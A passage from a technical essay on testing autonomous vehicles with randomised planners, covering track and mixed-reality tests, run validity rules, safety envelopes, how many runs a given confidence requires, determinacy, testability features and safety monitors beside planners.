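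Testers first measure how fast the vehicle drives with nobody else on the road. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 settled at 8.94 m/s (20 miles an hour) on the test road. The speed also depends on the manoeuvre. In simulation, the open-source system Autoware.Universe drove at 8.3 m/s on straight roads in several tests but at 3.6 m/s when turning right.

The measured speed determines how difficult each case is. Suppose a dummy child enters the lane 6.5 m ahead. At 8.94 m/s, the vehicle has to brake at 6.1 m/s² to stop in time, ignoring any delay in its response. This is below the limit of 7.06 m/s² that Liu and colleagues assume for a dry road. At 10 m/s, the vehicle would need 7.7 m/s², which exceeds that limit, so it could not pass the test by braking.

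On the track, the dummy car and the dummy child stood on low robot platforms that a vehicle can drive over. Satellite receivers on the Tesla and the platforms reported their positions continuously, and the control system adjusted each platform's motion until the specified starting conditions held, at which point the test began. The receiver was the only device the testers attached to the Tesla, and the system sent the car no information. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing outside a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues present these runs as showing that the procedure works, since ten are far too few to assess the software.

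Robot platforms become impractical when a test needs dozens of road users. For those tests, Liu and colleagues used mixed reality, in which a real vehicle drives on an empty track among simulated traffic. The vehicle was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe. The system copied its position into the simulation, where the other cars reacted to it, and sent their positions back to the vehicle's software. It also synchronised the simulated traffic lights with the real ones on the track.

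In one run, the Lincoln approached a junction on a green light while a simulated car ran the red light from the side. The Lincoln slowed, but not enough to avoid a collision, which caused no damage because the other car was simulated. A simulated car has no tyres or motors to limit its acceleration, so the tester can time its arrival more freely than a robot platform's. Delays in the link between the track and the simulation still matter, because a real vehicle at 10 m/s moves 1 m during a delay of a tenth of a second.

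For these runs, Liu and colleagues bypassed the perception software and gave the planner the exact positions of the simulated cars, so the tests did not cover detection. The Mcity system can also insert simulated cars into the camera images. This would test perception too, but the result would then depend on how closely those images resemble real ones.

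## Deciding which runs count and how many are needed

After a few days at the track, a tester may have 100 recordings of a driverless vehicle approaching a dummy pedestrian. In some the dummy started late, in others the vehicle slowed down before the encounter, and a few ended in a collision. The tester can judge each recording by answering three questions in order:

1. Did the specified scenario occur within its tolerances?
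2. Did the vehicle stay within its safety envelope, the set of states that the tester regards as safe, whichever path the vehicle took to reach them?
3. Did it stay there because it responded to the dummy?

If the answer to the first question is no, the run is invalid and cannot show how the vehicle handles the specified scenario. The tester should still answer the second question, because a collision with a dummy matters even in an invalid run.

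### Whether the scenario occurred

The tester should write the validity rule before the first run, because anyone who writes it afterwards will be tempted to find a reason to exclude an awkward collision. The rule should depend only on what the tester supplied and on what the vehicle did before it could respond. In the earlier specification for a pedestrian crossing, the vehicle must stay within 1 km/h of 40 km/h for the five seconds before the dummy starts. Someone who sees only that part of the recording can check this without knowing how the run ended.

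*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counted a simulated run as valid if the vehicle crossed safely, caused a collision, or halted indefinitely because it found no safe opportunity to cross. If the simulator crashed or the program failed, the researchers discarded the log and repeated the condition until they had about 50 valid runs. Keeping the indefinite halts was sensible because they are part of the vehicle's behaviour. Discarding every program failure is riskier, because a crash in the driving software would be a failure of the vehicle. The researchers did not archive the seed for each run, which makes it harder to recreate a discarded run and check why it failed.

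### Safety envelopes as pass criteria

A randomised planner can drive the same test well in many ways, so a tester who compares each run with one reference path will fail good runs. The tester can avoid this by checking each run against an envelope, which is a set of limits the vehicle must stay within. For the 3 m alley, the envelope might require the 2 m wide vehicle to stay at least 20 cm from each wall, drive no faster than 10 km/h, and always be able to stop before reaching a person ahead. The vehicle could then drive down the middle or 25 cm from the left wall and meet the wall limit, but it would fail if it came within 10 cm of a wall, even without touching it.

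The stopping condition has a simple form. If the vehicle's speed is v, its brakes take t seconds to act and then slow it at b, and the tester wants a margin m, the gap g to the person must satisfy

g ≥ vt + v²/(2b) + m.

At 10 km/h, with t = 0.5 s, b = 6 m/s² and m = 1 m, the vehicle needs 3.0 m.

The same settings would be unfair in the pedestrian crossing. At 40 km/h they require a gap of 16.8 m, but the dummy enters the lane when the vehicle is 14 m away, so every vehicle that holds its speed would leave the envelope at that moment. With b = 8 m/s² and no margin, the required gap is 13.3 m, and a vehicle that reacts at once can stay inside. Failing a vehicle on the first settings would be a false rejection, and such errors can be common. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous scenarios. The analysis attributed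 151 of the accidents to the other vehicles.

Counting only collisions is not enough, because bad driving does not always cause a collision, and a collision is sometimes the safest choice left. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) explain this in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, a proposal published by the British company FiveAI. They propose an automated test oracle, a program that works out the expected result, compares it with what happened and decides whether the two are close enough. According to *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, this makes the oracle safety-critical, because a mistake in it can let a dangerous vehicle pass.

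A collision count can miss aggressive driving and over-reaction, as Liu and colleagues found in simulation. Autoware.Universe avoided a collision in all 36 cases in which another vehicle encroached on its lane from the same direction, but they classed its behaviour before the encroachment as aggressive in 51% of those cases. When another car cut in, it again had no collisions but over-reacted in 81% of cases. Hard braking can cause a following car to run into the vehicle, so an envelope may need limits on braking as well as on distance. The envelope also needs a condition on progress, because a vehicle that never moves can satisfy nearly every distance limit. The manufacturer can use the same envelope in a run-time monitor, which checks the limits while the vehicle is on the road.

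Measurement and simulation errors can make it unclear whether a vehicle passed a test. If the smallest permitted distance is 20 cm, the simulated vehicle keeps 25 cm, and the simulator's positions can be off by 10 cm, the tester cannot tell whether the real vehicle would have passed. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends that tool developers report this uncertainty with the result, and acknowledges that the verdict may stay unresolved.

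### Whether the vehicle passed for the right reason

In Koopman's example, a vehicle with a random planner avoids hitting a pedestrian by luck, although its software did not detect her. Such a run passes the first two checks but should fail the third. The tester can recognise it from three internal signals if the developers have built in the observability points that Koopman and Wagner recommend.

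| Signal | What a genuine response looks like | What suggests luck |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A tracked object appears at the pedestrian's position before the vehicle brakes or steers | No tracked object, or one in the wrong place |
| Prediction | The software expects the pedestrian to cross the vehicle's lane | It expects the pedestrian to stand still or walk away |
| Chosen plan | The planner rejects paths that would meet the pedestrian's, and the new plan follows the detection | The vehicle was already turning, or braked for something else |

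The timing of these signals matters as much as their content. If the vehicle begins to brake 0.3 seconds before the tracked object appears, it must have braked for another reason.

When the log is ambiguous, the tester can replay the recorded messages to the planner with the same seed but without the pedestrian. If the planner chooses a path through the place where she was walking, her presence changed the original plan. If the plan stays the same, the vehicle may still have behaved correctly, because its path might have been clear. The tester can then move the recorded pedestrian into that path and replay the messages again. If the plan still does not change, the planner is not responding to her. A neural network that turns camera images directly into a path may have no separate detection signal, so the tester has to compare runs with and without the dummy.

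Repeating a test exposes lucky passes only if a vehicle that ignores the pedestrian would often hit her. Suppose such a vehicle's random path crosses hers on 30% of runs. It then has a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row (0.7³) and a 3% chance of passing ten.

Testers can improve their chances by choosing a scenario that a vehicle would fail if it did nothing. Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the vehicle can pass without changing its initial speed. Their example is a vehicle that merges into a main road as another car approaches. Let x_e and x_a be the distances of the vehicle and the other car from the merge point, and v_e and v_a their speeds. If neither changes speed, they can collide only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same time, which requires

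|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a.

At equal speeds and with d = 5 m, the two distances must differ by no more than 10 m. If the tester picks both at random between 0 and 100 m, this happens in only 19% of runs, so a vehicle that does not react to other traffic passes at least 81% of them. The pedestrian crossing does not have this weakness, because a vehicle that does not react hits the dummy.

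A vehicle may also pass because its developers have, perhaps unintentionally, fitted it to the test. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* mentions randomly varying the test as a remedy, but warns that the variation has to cover every relevant aspect. Changing only where a pedestrian dummy crosses does not show whether the vehicle recognises just that dummy, so the tester should also change the dummy's clothes and size.

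If the tester cannot establish why the vehicle passed, they should report the run as an unexplained pass. The cautious choice is to count it as a failure when calculating a failure rate.

### The runs that testers discard

Suppose 40 of the 100 attempts are valid and 2 of those end in a collision. The collision rate is 5% of valid runs but 2% of attempts. The rate per valid run estimates how often the vehicle collides once the specified encounter has occurred. The rate per attempt also depends on how often the tester managed to produce the encounter, so an unreliable dummy can make a vehicle look safer.

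That seems to favour the 5%, but it depends on why the other 60 runs were invalid. They might break down as follows:

| What happened | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| The specified encounter occurred | 40 | 2 |
| The vehicle detected the dummy at the roadside and slowed early | 35 | 0 |
| The dummy started late or left its path | 20 | 0 |
| The recording failed | 5 | 0 |

The tester can discard the last 25 runs with little risk of bias, since the vehicle did not cause the equipment faults. But discarding the 35 early slowdowns would remove the vehicle's best behaviour from the results. The collision rate was 2.7% among the 75 runs in which the tester's equipment worked.

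Suppose a less cautious vehicle takes the same test with the same 25 equipment faults. It never slows early, so it has 75 valid runs, and it collides in 3 of them. Its collision rate is 4% of valid runs, which looks better than the first vehicle's 5%, even though it hit the dummy three times and the first vehicle only twice. This is too few runs to tell which vehicle is safer, but the bias would remain even with thousands of runs.

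Discarding runs can also make a vehicle look safer than it is. If the vehicle speeds up to 43 km/h just before the dummy starts moving and then hits the dummy, the run is outside the speed tolerance and the collision isn't counted. A vehicle may slow down early because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, so the tester should check the log before crediting it with caution.

Deciding which runs count is difficult because a vehicle needs two abilities. Liu and colleagues separately test how it responds to dangerous situations and how well it stays out of them, for example by not lingering in another driver's blind spot. The first test puts the vehicle into chosen encounters, and the second lets it drive among simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate per mile. Avoiding danger improves the result of the second test because uneventful miles count towards the rate. Autoware.Universe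 had about three crashes per thousand miles in that test, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

A tester who runs only the first kind of test should report at least:

- the number of attempts, and the number of valid runs;
- the cause of every invalid run, with the vehicle's own choices separate from equipment faults;
- the outcome of every run, including collisions and departures from the envelope in invalid runs;
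- the validity rule, and any change made to it after testing began;
- the failure rate among valid runs, with its uncertainty.

The uncertainty is often larger than people expect. With 2 collisions in 40 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from 0.6% to 17%.

### How many runs are enough

In the FiveAI proposal, Koopman and colleagues suggest verifying non-deterministic behaviour by running a single test case several times and, where possible, using probability to work out how many runs a given level of confidence requires. They also want tools that make runs repeatable for debugging. The proposal does not include the calculation, which is short.

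Let p be the probability that the vehicle fails a valid run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it passes all n is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit p_0, the tester needs enough runs that a vehicle exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p_0)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p_0).

For a limit of 5% this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs without a failure. For 1% it gives 299. A quick approximation is 3/p_0. By the same rule, a target of a billion hours between failures takes about three billion hours to demonstrate. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the safety standard ISO 21448 sets the distance for road tests in this way.

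Only valid runs count towards the required number. If 40% of attempts are valid, 59 valid runs take about 148 attempts on average. At six minutes per attempt, that is almost 15 hours of track time.

Shorter tests often miss infrequent failures. A vehicle that fails 2% of runs has an 82% chance of passing ten in a row (0.98^10), and a 30% chance of passing 59. Liu and colleagues run each case three times and fail the vehicle if it collides in any run. After three passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate in that case is still 63%. The limit is much tighter over a group of cases. The 36 cut-in cases amount to 108 runs, and if these are independent, passing them all limits the average failure rate across the cases to 2.7% at the same confidence. The test could still miss a fault confined to one case.

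"95% confidence" means that a vehicle whose failure rate p is at or above the limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that p is below the limit. A Bayesian calculation does give that probability, by starting from a probability distribution for p and updating it with the results. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, 58 passes are enough for 95%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that prior knowledge about the vehicle can sometimes provide enough confidence from limited data, but that the answer is only as reliable as the description of that knowledge. One safeguard is to consider every prior distribution that fits the available evidence and report the most pessimistic result.

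A plan that allows no failures is hard on good vehicles. One that fails only 1% of runs has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59. The tester can allow a few failures by planning more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 5% | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the row before testing starts. Suppose a tester plans 59 runs, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 93. A vehicle with a failure rate of exactly 5% can then pass with either no failures in 59 runs or one in 93, which raises its chance of passing from just under 5% to 7.5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore rules out extending a fixed test after a failure.

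Researchers looking for simulator errors sometimes use the opposite rule. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* confirmed a failure only if it occurred in every repeated execution, and used preliminary experiments to choose the number of repeats. This rule filters out failures that only one simulator produces. With a randomised planner, it would also filter out real failures, since a failure that occurs on half of all runs has only a 3% chance of occurring five times in a row.

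### When the runs are not independent

Fifty-nine runs with the same seed in a repeatable simulator count as one run, because each repeats the same result. Track runs can also lack independence, even when their seeds differ, because all the runs on one afternoon share the same sunlight, road temperature, dummy and any camera misalignment.

Suppose low sun makes the vehicle fail every run on one day in ten. Its overall failure rate is 10%, so 59 independent runs would have only a 0.2% chance of missing the problem. If the tester does all 59 runs on one day, that chance is 90%. Spreading them over ten days, with about six runs a day, cuts it to 35%. More runs on the same days would not reduce it further.

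A run can also directly affect later runs, through the vehicle's memory or an overheated processor. Resetting the memory, spacing out the runs and randomising their order all help. The tester can check for remaining dependence by seeing whether failures cluster by day, vehicle or position in the sequence.

In simulation, a search program may generate the same test repeatedly without the tester noticing. Li and colleagues report that 52 of 330 scenarios from one program, DoppelTest, ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect how the vehicle should drive. A failure rate calculated from all 52 would mostly measure how often the program generated duplicates.

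The calculation assumes a constant failure probability, but Zhao and colleagues list software updates and changing surroundings among the reasons it may not be constant. A tester can add passes from an older version to the evidence only if there are grounds for believing that the update did not affect the behaviour under test.

### Stopping early

Sequential testing lets the tester check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Unlike extending a fixed test, it uses a stopping rule designed in advance to account for the repeated checks. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot control programs, warns that without such a correction, stopping whenever the results look good raises the false positive rate.

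The classic method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the tester wants to accept a vehicle that fails 1% of runs and reject one that fails 5%, with at most about a 5% chance of error in either case. After k passes and f failures, the score is

S = k ln(0.99/0.95) + f ln(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.041k − 1.609f.

The tester accepts the vehicle when S reaches 2.94, rejects it when S falls to −2.94, and otherwise continues. With no failures, acceptance takes 72 runs. Two failures in the first eight runs are enough for rejection.

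A fixed test with the same error rates needs 181 runs and allows four failures. The sequential test takes about 107 runs on average for the vehicle that fails 1% of the time and 64 for the one that fails 5%. A much worse vehicle, with a 20% failure rate, is usually rejected after 10 to 15 runs. The saving is least certain for a vehicle with a failure rate of about 2.5%, because its score can stay between the two limits for a long time. The tester should therefore set a maximum number of runs beforehand and account for that maximum when calculating the error rates.

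Researchers have similarly reduced the number of trials needed to compare robot control programs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a sequential method that controls the error rate when deciding which of two programs succeeds more often. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests needed significantly fewer trials on average to reach a decision than fixed batches of 1,000, and that graded scores can reduce the number further than pass-or-fail results. On a track, the tester could record how far from the dummy the vehicle stopped. A vehicle that repeatedly stops 10 cm away is concerning long before its first collision, although two vehicles with the same average distance may still differ in how often they collide.

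### What a pass from one starting state shows about others

All these runs began from one specified state. Testers cannot run 59 tests from every similar state, so they would like to conclude from these runs that the vehicle copes with those states too. Li and colleagues identified two properties that would justify this conclusion and tested eight open driving systems for them. Four were modular, including Apollo and Autoware, and four were end-to-end neural networks.

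The first property is determinacy. Suppose a vehicle drives through states q_0 to q_n while the other road users move through s_0 to s_n. If the tester starts a new run with the vehicle at q_i and the other road users at s_i, moving as before, a determinate vehicle again drives through q_(i+1) to q_n. A passed test from q_0 therefore also covers tests started from each state the vehicle visited on the way.

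Braking at a constant rate b has this property. After a distance x, a vehicle that began at speed v has speed v′, where

v′² = v² − 2bx.

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v′²/(2b) to stop from speed v′, whatever the speed at which braking began. Only one of the eight systems, the autopilot supplied with the LGSVL simulator, braked determinately. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 m. A tester who saw either system stop safely from the higher speed could easily and wrongly assume that it would also stop safely if it started braking at the lower speed from the corresponding distance.

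None of the eight accelerated consistently under the same conditions. In one test, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 m from a junction at 5.0 m/s, with another car approaching, and crossed safely. After 2.7 m it was travelling at 6.3 m/s. When the researchers started a new run at that point and speed, with the approaching car where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two cars collided.

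Hidden software state, such as a previous plan, may explain some of these differences. The tester could check by restoring a snapshot of that state. If the vehicle then continues as before, its position and speed did not fully describe the starting state.

Li and colleagues' determinacy condition differs from determinism because it allows a vehicle to choose between several manoeuvres, provided it carries out each one consistently. A planner that makes fresh random draws every tenth of a second does not meet this condition exactly, but a statistical version can hold. If the probabilities of the planner's next moves depend only on the present state, including the planner's memory, a run that starts at q_i has the same chance of failure as one that reaches q_i from an earlier state. The tester can check this by repeating both kinds of run and comparing their failure rates and ranges of speeds.

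The second property, which Li and colleagues call rationality, is that a vehicle that passes a hard case also passes easier ones. Five of the eight systems violated it. Apollo did so in 3.9% of lane-change cases, and the four end-to-end systems did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the scenarios where the problem occurred. A vehicle that fails a few per cent of runs at random would produce the same pattern, so the tester should repeat the easier case before concluding that the planner is inconsistent. The end-to-end system LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 m, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

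Liu and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption, that a vehicle which passes one case will very probably pass others close to it. They make the size of this neighbourhood inversely proportional to the risk, so test cases are closer together where the situation is more dangerous. In their cut-in example, they assume that a passed case has no hidden failures in its neighbourhood. The resulting 95% confidence therefore depends on how well the cases cover the range of distances and speeds, and does not account for a planner that passes a case on one random draw but would fail it on another. The assumption is weakest near a threshold, such as the gap width at which the vehicles tested by Bulat and colleagues changed their decision.

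A tester who does not want to assume any of this can choose a new starting state for each run. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario as

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where x is a concrete scenario, Op(x) describes how often it occurs in operation, and I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it passes. For a randomised planner, I(x) has to become the probability of failing that scenario. If the tester draws 59 independent scenarios from Op(x) and the vehicle passes them all, θ is below 5% with 95% confidence, whether or not the vehicle is determinate. But θ is an average. A vehicle that always fails in one starting state out of 100 still has a 55% chance of passing all 59 runs, and the tester would need further runs from that state to find the fault.

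## Designing the vehicle so that it can be tested

Barriers across the wide road and dummies that adjust their speed let testers control a vehicle from outside. In their slides, Koopman and Wagner note that testers put significant effort into forcing or "tricking" a robot into the behaviour they want. Developers can spare them much of this effort by building controls and record-keeping into the software, and by choosing a planner, or a check on the planner, that is easier to test.

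### Controls and records to build in

| Feature | What it gives the tester | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Settable seeds | The same random draws again, or fresh ones on demand | Accept a seed for each module and log it |
| Saved and restored state | A start from any recorded moment | Keep everything the software remembers in one declared place |
| Route control | A run through the alley without a barrier | Accept points that the vehicle must pass without stopping |
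| Logged plans | The reason for each choice | Record every candidate path, its score and any reason for rejecting it |
| Fixed computing budget | The same amount of search on every run | Limit the number of candidates instead of the time |

Restoring a saved state is easiest if the software calculates each step from a declared state and the latest inputs. Li and colleagues describe such a design with a function π, which gives the vehicle's next state

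q′ = π(q, s)

from its present state q and the state s of its surroundings. The software produces a whole manoeuvre by applying π repeatedly. This makes the vehicle determinate, so a restarted run continues as the original did, provided q includes everything that affects the next step, even timers.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers aim for this property from the start. Predictable braking would also make some tests unnecessary. Suppose that, over any given braking distance, a vehicle that starts faster never ends up slower than one that starts more slowly. A safe stop from 40 km/h then shows that the vehicle would also stop safely from any lower speed at the same distance from the obstacle.

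In *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007) demonstrated route control in flight. Their unmanned aircraft had to fly from a point 75 feet to the right of a simulated hovering aircraft to a point 75 feet to its left, so the straight path led through the obstacle. The researchers could command five different avoidance manoeuvres by changing parameters in the guidance software, which still worked out each path itself.

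Logging every candidate path takes little storage. If a planner evaluates 300 candidates ten times a second, and each has 50 points described by three four-byte numbers, the log grows by 1.8 megabytes a second. One uncompressed two-megapixel camera produces about 100 times as much. With such a log, testers could have found out from a single run why Apollo did not change lanes when the lane centres were 3.88 m apart.

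With a fixed computing budget, the planner generates fewer candidates than it normally could, because it must be able to finish even when the processor is busy. Suppose a candidate normally takes 0.2 milliseconds to generate but can take 0.5. The planner can normally generate 500 candidates in a tenth of a second, but the budget must be set at 200. If each candidate has a 1% chance of going through the alley, the planner finds the alley in 99% of rounds with 500 candidates and 87% with 200. The developer can recover some of this loss by reserving a processor core for the planner.

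The software platform underneath the planner can also make runs differ. Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019) found in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* that Adaptive AUTOSAR, an industry standard for car software, lacked adequate mechanisms to enforce deterministic execution. Even the brake assistant that the AUTOSAR consortium supplied as a demonstration was non-deterministic. Menard and colleagues redesigned it to be deterministic while keeping the platform's own communication system.

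### Test mode and the vehicle on sale

Developers often put such controls in a test mode, which creates a risk that the vehicle tested will behave differently from the one customers get. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their full emission controls only then. A test mode can also change an automated vehicle's behaviour unintentionally. For example, extra logging may slow the planner, or the mode may switch off a safety function that interferes with the test.

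A developer and a tester can check for differences as follows:

1. Compare a digital fingerprint of the software in the test vehicle with that of the version on sale. Test mode should change settings, never code.
2. Leave the logging switched on in vehicles on sale, so that it takes the same processor time there.
3. Record the messages from a drive with test mode off, then replay them to the planner with test mode on and the same seeds. The plans should match.
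4. Repeat a sample of scenarios in both modes and compare measurements such as planning time and the distance at which braking begins.
5. Run some final tests with test mode off, using only barriers and the destination to direct the vehicle.

The fourth check needs measurements because failures are too rare to compare. If the distance at which braking begins varies with a standard deviation of 50 cm, 30 runs in each mode are enough to distinguish a difference of more than about 25 cm from chance. The tester would need about 770 runs in each mode to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

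Developers should also require a physical key for the controls and prevent test mode from starting during a passenger journey. Otherwise, someone could restore an old software state in a moving vehicle and erase its record of a pedestrian ahead.

### Planners that repeat themselves

Developers can also make the planner itself easier to test. The table compares three ways of doing this.

| Design | What repeats | What still varies | Main weakness |
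|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic planner | The path, given identical inputs | Sensor noise and message timing | It can miss a route every time it meets a certain scene |
| Randomised planner with a fixed seed in service | The path, given identical inputs and a fixed computing budget | Sensor noise and message timing | The whole fleet shares the same unlucky draws |
| Randomised or learned planner with a monitor | The monitor's verdict on a given path in a given scene | The path | Perception errors can get past both |

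If the planner is deterministic, engineers can reproduce a planning fault in a unit test without a random seed. One such planner, a lattice search, lays a regular pattern of positions and headings over the road, joins them with short curves that the vehicle can drive, and picks the chain of curves with the best score. Another kind, an optimiser, starts from a rough path and adjusts it step by step to improve its score. The rough path is often the previous plan, and it can determine which side of an obstacle the final path passes, so the tester still has to restore that plan.

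A lattice can also miss the alley. If its rows run parallel to the alley and are 1.5 m apart, and the usable strip is 1 m wide, a row falls inside the strip for only two-thirds of the possible alignments. If the pattern moves with the vehicle, starting 20 cm further left can change whether the planner finds the route. The tester needs fewer repeats from each starting position than with a randomised planner, but has to try more positions.

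Neidhoefer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of determinism that help explain why track runs still vary. A system has ideal determinism if identical inputs and initial conditions always produce identical outputs. It has functional determinism if its outputs repeat when the inputs and initial conditions match as closely as an observer can measure. In their example, an aircraft turns right if an obstacle is at zero degrees or more and left otherwise, so it turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01°. To an observer who can measure angles only to within one degree, the aircraft's turns appear random.

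Neidhoefer and colleagues also simulated five vehicles on converging paths, using a method with no random draws. They ran the simulation four times with slight noise in the starting positions. The runs looked alike at first, but the vehicles then avoided each other in very different ways. With another method, the vehicles took predictable paths despite much more noise and passed each other on the right, as pilots do.

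Testers on a track need functional determinism, and removing the random draws is not enough to provide it. A fixed preference for one route helps with close decisions. In the earlier example, the wide road was 1 second quicker on average, the planner's estimate varied by 2 seconds, and the planner chose the alley in 31% of plans. If the planner takes the alley only when it estimates that the alley is at least 5 seconds quicker, that share falls to about 0.1%. But the same difficulty then arises when the alley is actually 5 seconds quicker, and the planner again switches back and forth between the routes.

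Predictability also matters to other road users. If two aircraft meet head-on at the same altitude and each turns left or right at random, they choose conflicting directions half the time. Neidhoefer and colleagues use this example to argue for deterministic behaviour in civil airspace, though they accept that such behaviour could be a disadvantage against an enemy.

### A fixed seed in service

A developer can keep a randomised planner and give every vehicle the same seed. If the planner also does a fixed amount of computation, it behaves like a deterministic one, and engineers can reproduce a plan from a customer's journey using the messages and the planner's saved state. Learned planners can work this way too. According to UL, a safety testing company, developers can make machine learning models computationally deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. UL treats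 correct behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem, since a deterministic model can still give wrong outputs.

If the planner restarts its sequence of random numbers in every planning round, a vehicle waiting at the entrance to the alley may never find the way in. When the first 300 candidates miss the alley, the same 300 will miss it again a tenth of a second later. If the planner instead draws new numbers each round and misses the alley in 5% of rounds, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is less than one in a trillion. Using a separate seed for each round, as in repeatable simulation, avoids the problem, provided the vehicle saves the round number.

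If customers' vehicles all use the same seed, a tester who uses it is testing the planner as sold, and can vary the starting position instead of the seed. But if the planner fails in a scene with that seed, every vehicle in the fleet may fail there too.

### A monitor beside the planner

Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions with a monitor/actuator pair. The complex part, which could be a randomised or learned planner, drives the vehicle. The monitor checks what it does and can overrule it. They argued that the complex algorithms remained very difficult to certify, but that this separation would let developers use existing software safety methods.

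The monitor uses safety envelopes. Koopman described two kinds in a 2017 keynote abstract, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. The vehicle may drive with full autonomy inside a "safe" envelope and must take a failsafe action inside an "unsafe" one. If there are several envelopes, the vehicle must be inside all the safe ones to continue normally, and entering any unsafe one triggers the failsafe action. Koopman wrote that operating in the gap between safe and unsafe envelopes requires human supervision, so the developer of a driverless vehicle has to eliminate the gap or treat it as unsafe.

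In the alley, such a monitor could work as follows:

1. The planner sends a path with a speed at each point.
2. The monitor checks that the path arrived on time, is complete and is physically possible for the brakes and tyres.
3. It calculates the space the vehicle would occupy along the path and measures the distance to each wall and to any person ahead.
4. It compares these distances and the speed with the envelope, which can be the one that testers use to judge runs in the alley.
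5. If every condition holds, it passes the path to the controller.
6. If one fails, it rejects the path, logs the reason and tries the next option, such as another candidate, a simpler planner's path or a controlled stop.

If the randomised planner proposes a path 15 cm from a wall, inside the 20 cm margin, the monitor rejects it regardless of how the planner generated it. This makes the check much easier to test, because a tester can send the monitor thousands of dangerous paths in a unit test, including some that the planner would draw once in a million rounds, without making the planner produce them. Whole-vehicle tests are still necessary to show that the response to a rejected path works and that the vehicle makes progress.

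A simple envelope may forbid too much. If the monitor always required 50 cm on each side, a 2 m wide vehicle could use a 3 m alley only by driving exactly down the middle. Letting the margin depend on speed would allow more paths, but engineers would have more rules to verify. Koopman expected this trade-off between simplicity and permissiveness.

The monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it can detect. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path on one run in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99.9% of the dangers it has the information to recognise. If their failures were independent, a dangerous path would get through on one run in a million. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths arise because perception missed a pedestrian, and the monitor uses the same list of objects, a dangerous path gets through on about one run in 10,000. Giving the monitor a separate sensor would reduce these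 shared failures.

*Mosaic* (2026) pairs a version of FlowDrive, a learned planner, with PDM-Closed, a rule-based one. A verifier checks the path from each, and the system chooses between the valid ones by cost. If both paths fail, the system makes an emergency stop, which does not have to pass verification because there is no other option. The rule-based planner is a strong alternative, scoring 92.12 alone in the nuPlan simulation benchmark with traffic that reacts to the vehicle, compared with 85.37 for FlowDrive alone.

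According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), learned methods in vehicles on the road often choose only the manoeuvre, while more predictable conventional methods act as a lower-level safeguard.

### When stopping is dangerous

A monitor that always responds with an emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h with a car 20 m behind it at the same speed. The vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 12 m. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², that car needs 35 m to stop but has only 32 m. If the vehicle instead brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 24 m and the car behind stops with more than 9 m to spare. The monitor should therefore brake only as hard as the danger ahead requires.

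False alarms add to this risk. A monitor that checks ten paths a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects a path once in a million checks, each vehicle has an unnecessary intervention about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has about 36 an hour.

Where the vehicle stops also matters, since it may block an ambulance if it halts in the alley and is in the path of a train if it halts on a level crossing. Developers can reduce the danger with graded responses. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska propose that a train unsure of its position slow down until it passes a trackside beacon, and that a person take over, remotely if possible, if the train loses a vital function. Fixed rules can govern these changes of mode without AI. A road vehicle could similarly slow down, leave the alley and then park.

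Testers have to examine each response from the states in which the monitor would trigger it. They can inject a false alarm at a chosen point, such as halfway through an alley, which is easier than waiting for the planner to make a real mistake there.

### Whether random algorithms belong in safety-critical systems

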